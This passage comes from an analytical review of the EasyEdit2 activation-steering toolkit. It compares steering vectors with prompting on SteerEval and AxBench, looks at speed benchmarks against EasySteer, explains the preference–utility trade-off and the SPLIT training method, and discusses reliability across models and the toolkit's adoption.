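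An appendix adds a fourth domain, reasoning patterns, such as deducing a conclusion strictly from stated premises. The vectors did worse here even at the coarse level, where DiffMean scored 2.04 and RePS 2.69 on Gemma, against 3.08 and 3.60 for prompts. The concepts do not include shorter deliberation, so these results do not directly test the 2025 example, but they give little reason to expect vectors to control reasoning well.

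Xu and colleagues compared the judge's concept grades with human grades on 432 replies and found a correlation of 0.86 overall and 0.96 at the finest level, so judging error is unlikely to explain the large gap at that level. They did not compare the instruction and fluency grades with human grades, and those grades matter most when the scores are close. Each figure in the table also covers only eight concepts, so small differences, including RePS's lead at the middle level, could change with another set. SteerEval has no safety domain and tests one concept at a time in single-turn exchanges, so it does not follow up on the toxicity scores from 2025.

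### Why prompting looked weak in 2025 and strong in 2026

The 2025 experiment may have used base models, which only continue text and often ignore instructions. In the EasyEdit2 paper, Xu and colleagues write "Gemma-2-9B-it" (the "it" stands for instruction-tuned) for the demonstrations but "Gemma-2-9B" for the measurements, and they call the two measured models "the base models". The high toxicity of the unsteered outputs, about 42%, also suggests a base model.

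The names are not enough to answer the question, because "base model" can simply mean the model that an experiment starts from, and researchers often drop the suffix. For example, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) state in *AxBench* that they write "Gemma-2-9B" for Gemma-2-9B-it.

AxBench, released in January 2025, three months before the EasyEdit2 paper, also provides the best earlier evidence on prompting. It tested steering towards 500 concepts on instruction-tuned Gemma models with two billion and nine billion weights. A judge model gave the same three kinds of grade as in SteerEval, but on a scale from 0 to 2. Prompts averaged 0.894, DiffMean 0.239 and sparse autoencoder features 0.165. The best steering vector, a learned one called ReFT-r1, averaged 0.543. Prompts improved from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while DiffMean stayed at 0.24 on both. This would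 be expected if prompting depends on how well a model follows instructions.

These results also make bad prompts a less likely explanation for the weak 2025 scores. Xu and colleagues attribute those scores partly to prompt quality, and Wang and colleagues argue that prompts need expert wording and are sensitive to minor changes. But EasyEdit2 took its method of generating prompts from AxBench, where the resulting prompts beat every steering vector. The method works on instruction-tuned models, although a particular prompt may still have been poor.

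The type of model probably explains only part of the difference, because the two experiments also measured different things. The 2025 target scores count only whether the behaviour appeared, and both behaviours were broad. SteerEval's coarse concept grades are the nearest equivalent, and the vectors lead on those even with instruction-tuned Gemma. DiffMean averages 3.02 over the three domains and RePS 3.10, while both kinds of prompt average about 2.7. The prompts catch up on the overall score, which also includes instruction-following and fluency, and they score higher than the vectors when the concepts are more specific. Xu and colleagues suggest that this effect of specificity also helps explain the results of AxBench, whose concepts come from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features and are often narrow.

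Broad targets and a lenient measure may therefore explain much of CAA's lead over prompts in 2025. They do not explain why the prompt hardly reduced toxicity, when a plain prompt in SteerEval raised Gemma's coarse personality grade from 0.45 to 2.57. The use of a base model still seems the best explanation for that, though continuing an offensive sentence is also a different task from answering a question. Running the same prompts and vectors on the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model would separate these causes, but neither paper did so.

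Better steering vectors may narrow the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders because many features had poor labels. They relabelled features using the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Steering with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights. It still did not match prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels.

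Jørgensen and Hansen add that the comparison can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That complaint is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much of a concept a single direction captures, but it matters much less to someone choosing a method for an instruction-tuned model. Because the developer has already done that training, a prompt takes almost no effort to try, and the present evidence supports trying it first.

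## Speed, later research and adoption

Prompts also need no special software, whereas the speed of a steered model depends on the program that applies the vector. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), from a different group at Zhejiang University, criticise EasyEdit2 mainly for being slow. Their paper, released in September 2025 and revised in March 2026, compares their own framework, EasySteer, with EasyEdit2 and two other steering libraries, repeng and pyreft.

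### The EasySteer benchmark

The speed test measured how much steering slows text generation. It used one NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) and problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Each framework added a vector at all 28 layers for every generated token. The vectors contained only zeros, so they did not change the replies, and every framework produced the same amount of text.

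The table gives speeds in tokens per second. Short replies had up to 128 tokens and long ones up to 2,048.

| Framework | One short reply | One long reply | Long replies in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyEdit2 | 29.45 | 33.91 | – |
| repeng | 33.73 | 34.72 | 316.59 |
| pyreft | 27.82 | 27.85 | 652.63 |
| EasySteer | 53.33 | 56.84 | 7,074.04 |
| vLLM, no steering | 67.76 | 67.84 | 7,562.50 |

When generating one long reply at a time, EasyEdit2 was nearly as fast as repeng and faster than pyreft. EasySteer was about 1.7 times as fast as EasyEdit2, probably in large part because of the underlying software. EasyEdit2, repeng and pyreft all ran on Transformers, a general-purpose library from Hugging Face, while EasySteer ran on vLLM, an open-source engine for serving language models quickly. Xu, Mei and colleagues did not time Transformers without steering, so it is unclear how much EasyEdit2's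 own code slowed it down.

Xu, Mei and colleagues advertise a speedup of 10.8 to 22.3 times for EasySteer over existing frameworks. The lower number is the comparison with pyreft and the higher is the comparison with repeng, both from the last column. EasyEdit2 has no result in that column because, they report, it could not process several prompts together.

That hardly matters to someone chatting with a steered model, but it matters a great deal in research. EasyEdit2's own safety test has 1,200 prompts. At the measured speeds, EasyEdit2 would take about 87 minutes to write that many short replies one after another, while EasySteer would take about 17 seconds in batches. For this kind of work, the advertised speedups understate how much slower EasyEdit2 was.

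The second criticism is that EasyEdit2 can limit steering to certain layers and positions but not to certain tokens. Xu, Mei and colleagues used token-level control in EasySteer to shorten a model's reasoning, following an earlier method called SEAL. At each paragraph break, the software added one vector that encouraged carrying out the current step and two that discouraged rechecking and changing approach. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion weights used 40% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.3%. A version with seven billion weights used 13% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.5%. On a harder set of 500 problems, both models became more accurate and used fewer tokens.

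EasyEdit2 steered the larger model into a wrong answer about 9.11 and 9.8. These results are much better evidence that steering can shorten reasoning without ruining it, although the gain depends on the model and the problems. The method relied on a feature that EasyEdit2 reportedly lacked, so the results don't show that EasyEdit2 can do the same.

The truthfulness results are easier to apply to EasyEdit2, because they include plain CAA. Xu, Mei and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. CAA raised multiple-choice accuracy from 55.1% to 60.1% on a small Qwen model and from 50.6% to 56.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on written answers rose by less than three points on each model. The same vector at the same layer and strength should have much the same effect in EasyEdit2, so these modest gains give some support for using it to improve factuality.

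### What vLLM support covers now

ZJUNLP has since connected EasyEdit2 to vLLM. Exceeds AI's summary of one contributor's work dates this to October and November 2025, after the first version of the EasySteer paper. The paper's March 2026 revision still describes EasyEdit2 as lacking batching. In its README from the same month, ZJUNLP announces vLLM support and gives a one-line setting that turns it on. Because vLLM batches prompts by default, the criticism was probably out of date for some uses by then.

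According to the March README, vLLM could speed up vector generation for CAA, RePS, LM-Steer, STA, SAE features and Vector Prompt, but it could apply vectors only for CAA. Applying them is the slow part of a large test because the model has to generate every reply. ZJUNLP could probably extend support to STA and RePS without much work, since both produce ordinary steering vectors, but LM-Steer would need more work because it uses a matrix.

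On 8 July 2026, ZJUNLP announced a major upgrade on the repository's news list. It brought "expanded vLLM support", a unified steering workflow, compatibility with version 5 of Transformers and faster deployment across several worker processes. ZJUNLP did not name the methods that gained vLLM support or give any speeds in the announcement. Users can expect fast generation with CAA, but would need to check the current code before planning a large experiment with another method. Because of the upgrade, the EasySteer benchmark is no longer a reliable guide to EasyEdit2's speed.

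### Why a larger multiplier can stop helping

In the EasyEdit2 paper, Xu and colleagues warned that a larger multiplier does not reliably improve results, but they did not determine why. Several of them returned to the question in February 2026 with researchers at the technology company Alibaba. Their paper, *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), separates two effects of steering that a single score can confuse. Preference is the model's tendency towards the target concept. Utility is its ability to produce coherent text that does the task, regardless of preference. For example, a positive restaurant review and a negative one differ in preference but can have equal utility, while cheerful nonsense has very little utility.

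To measure both, they take a question with a matched pair of answers, A₊ for the wanted behaviour and A₋ for its opposite, and calculate the probability that the model gives to each:

preference log-odds = log [P(A₊) / P(A₋)]

utility log-odds = log [(P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋))]

Suppose an unsteered model gives the wanted answer a probability of 0.03 and the unwanted one 0.01. Its preference log-odds are log 3, or 1.1, and its utility log-odds are log (0.04/0.96), or −3.2. If strong steering changes the probabilities to 0.003 and 0.0001, the preference log-odds rise to 3.4 and the utility log-odds fall to −5.8. The steered model favours the wanted answer over the unwanted one much more strongly, but is less likely to give either.

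The utility measure is rather strict because it counts every reply other than the two reference answers as a failure. A steered model that writes a different but equally good review would get a lower utility score. The measure also depends on preference and utility being independent for a given question, which simplifies the algebra but may not hold for every concept.

Xu, Wu and colleagues calculated preference and utility over a range of multipliers on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their questions covered psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench. The preference curve was roughly straight at small multipliers, then bent, and finally levelled off. Utility was highest near a multiplier of zero, fell as steering grew stronger in either direction, and then levelled off.

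Changing weights instead of activations, including with LoRA, does not avoid the trade-off between preference and utility, since the researchers found that the curves had similar shapes. They point out that the two approaches are closely related. Many layers multiply their input by a table of weights and then add a fixed list of numbers, called a bias, so adding a steering vector there has the same effect as temporarily changing the bias.

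Their explanation is that training leaves a model's activations concentrated in a limited region, and that later layers work reliably only on activations in or near it. A small push along the steering direction stays close to this region and mostly changes preference. A large push leaves it, and the later layers can no longer interpret the activation properly. They write this as

preference log-odds = (α · m + β) · D(m) + c

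where m is the multiplier and α measures how well the steering vector lines up with the concept. β and c are constants, and D(m) is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the activation moves away from its usual region. Utility follows a similar formula without the α · m term, so steering affects it only through D(m).

As a simplified example, let α be 1, β and c be 0, and D(m) be 1/(1 + m²/16). Preference then rises from 0.94 at a multiplier of 1 to 2.0 at 4, then falls to 1.6 at 8 and 0.94 at 16, so steering 16 times as strongly produces no more of the behaviour. If D(m) falls more slowly, preference levels off instead of dropping.

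This explains part of the earlier warning, since stronger steering can stop helping or make things worse. It does not explain the repeated peaks that EasyEdit2 also describes, because the full formula allows at most one peak among positive multipliers. Those peaks may come from differences between prompts, noise in the scores, or something else in the later layers.

The fitted curves explain more than 95% of the variation in most settings, but this supports the explanation less than it seems to. The preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, including three in D(m) for positive multipliers and three for negative ones, so it can easily fit a smooth curve. The fit also doesn't directly measure how far activations have moved from their usual region. The trade-off is better established than the explanation, and it is reason enough to check the quality of replies as well as the strength of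 the behaviour at every multiplier.

### SPLIT

Xu, Wu and colleagues used this analysis to design a new way of training steering vectors, called SPLIT. It minimises the sum of two penalties:

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ · max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

L₊ and L₋ are the negative log-probabilities of the wanted and unwanted answers, and the other symbols are settings. The first two terms keep both answers probable, which protects utility. The unwanted answer is also fluent and relevant, so keeping it probable can help the vector learn what a sensible reply looks like. The last term raises the wanted answer's probability relative to the unwanted one's until the gap reaches θ.

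In these steering vector results, Gemma's score comes first and Qwen's second. SFT trains a vector simply to make the wanted answers more likely. The AxBench score combines the judge model's three grades.

| Method | Psychopathy, accuracy (%) | Power-seeking (0–4) | AxBench, overall (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50 / 50 | 1.87 / 2.24 | 0.495 / 0.471 |
| DiffMean | 53 / 55 | 2.95 / 3.17 | 1.055 / 0.995 |
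| SFT | 97 / 97 | 3.30 / 3.58 | 1.449 / 1.580 |
| RePS | 98 / 88 | 3.61 / 3.63 | 1.555 / 1.641 |
| SPLIT | 99 / 98 | 3.62 / 3.65 | 1.648 / 1.650 |

SPLIT came first in every column, but often by very little. The AxBench test had only 80 replies per method, so SPLIT's lead over RePS on Qwen totals less than one point across all 80. Its lead on Gemma is about ten times as large and more likely to be real. With the same training applied to weights instead of vectors, RePS had the better overall AxBench score in both Gemma comparisons. An appendix to the paper fairly describes the improvements as "sometimes incremental".

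The gap between trained and averaged vectors is much larger. DiffMean, the closest method here to CAA, barely moved the psychopathy score, while the trained vectors all reached at least 88%. Someone who gets a weak effect from CAA may gain more by switching to any trained vector than by choosing between RePS and SPLIT. The comparison has no prompting baseline, so it doesn't show whether SPLIT can match a good prompt.

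Xu, Wu and colleagues probably ran their experiments in EasyEdit2. They mention only that their settings largely follow the defaults of AxBench and EasyEdit2, but *How Steering Unlocks Controllable Large Models* describes EasyEdit2 as the software behind both their work and SteerEval. That article is a republished summary from Data Party THU, a Tsinghua University data-science outlet.

The library also appears to include SPLIT. Exceeds AI records that in February 2026 a contributor renamed a method from PRISM to "SPILT", presumably a misspelling of SPLIT, throughout the code and documentation. Data Party THU also lists SPLIT among the toolkit's methods. The March README does not include it among the methods that vLLM can speed up.

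### Reliability on other models and prompts

Almost all the evidence on EasyEdit2's results comes from versions of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. This is a narrow base, because steering methods can work well on the models their inventors chose and fail on others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

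EasyEdit2 cites this work when it asks users to keep the technology's limits in mind. The work is only indirect evidence about the framework, because Da Silva and colleagues did not test CAA, STA, LM-Steer or RePS. They tested DoLa, which contrasts the outputs of different layers to choose the next token, and two kinds of vector that make a model perform a task without worked examples in the prompt. Still, the original studies of the three methods they did test had also covered only a handful of models, which is a good reason not to assume that results on Gemma will hold for other models.

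More direct evidence shows that steering vectors are unreliable from one prompt to the next. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which vectors improved the average score but had no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others. Steering failed altogether for some behaviours, and vectors often worked less well when the prompts differed from those used to make them. EasyEdit2's 2025 results are all averages, so readers cannot tell, for example, how many replies became more toxic even though CAA improved safety overall.

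### Adoption

ZJUNLP has published further peer-reviewed work on steering since the EasyEdit2 paper appeared at EMNLP. *Why Steering Works* was published in July 2026 as a long paper at ACL, another leading conference in the field. The repository won a place in an open-source incentive programme of the China Computer Federation the same month.

EasyEdit2's popularity on GitHub is harder to interpret because it shares a repository with the older EasyEdit, which had been public since 2023. ZJUNLP's page showed about 2,500 stars for the repository in August 2025, and the count had reached 2,723 by February 2026. Starring a repository doesn't necessarily mean using it. Many of the stars also probably predate EasyEdit2, and the 200 or so added over those six months could have come from people interested in editing facts rather than steering.

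Research that relies on the tool would be better evidence of adoption, but the clearest examples, SteerEval and probably *Why Steering Works*, come from the group behind EasyEdit2 and its collaborators. The EasySteer team ran EasyEdit2 independently, which shows that others could install and operate it, but they used it for a speed comparison with their own tool rather than to study a model's behaviour.

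Nearly everyone who built EasyEdit2, measured or explained its results, or criticised its speed works at Zhejiang University. One author appears on both the EasySteer and SteerEval papers. Some of the methods have much broader support, since researchers elsewhere developed CAA, LM-Steer and RePS and tested them with their own code. The most useful new evidence on EasyEdit2 itself would come from a team at another institution running its steering methods on models that ZJUNLP has not tried.
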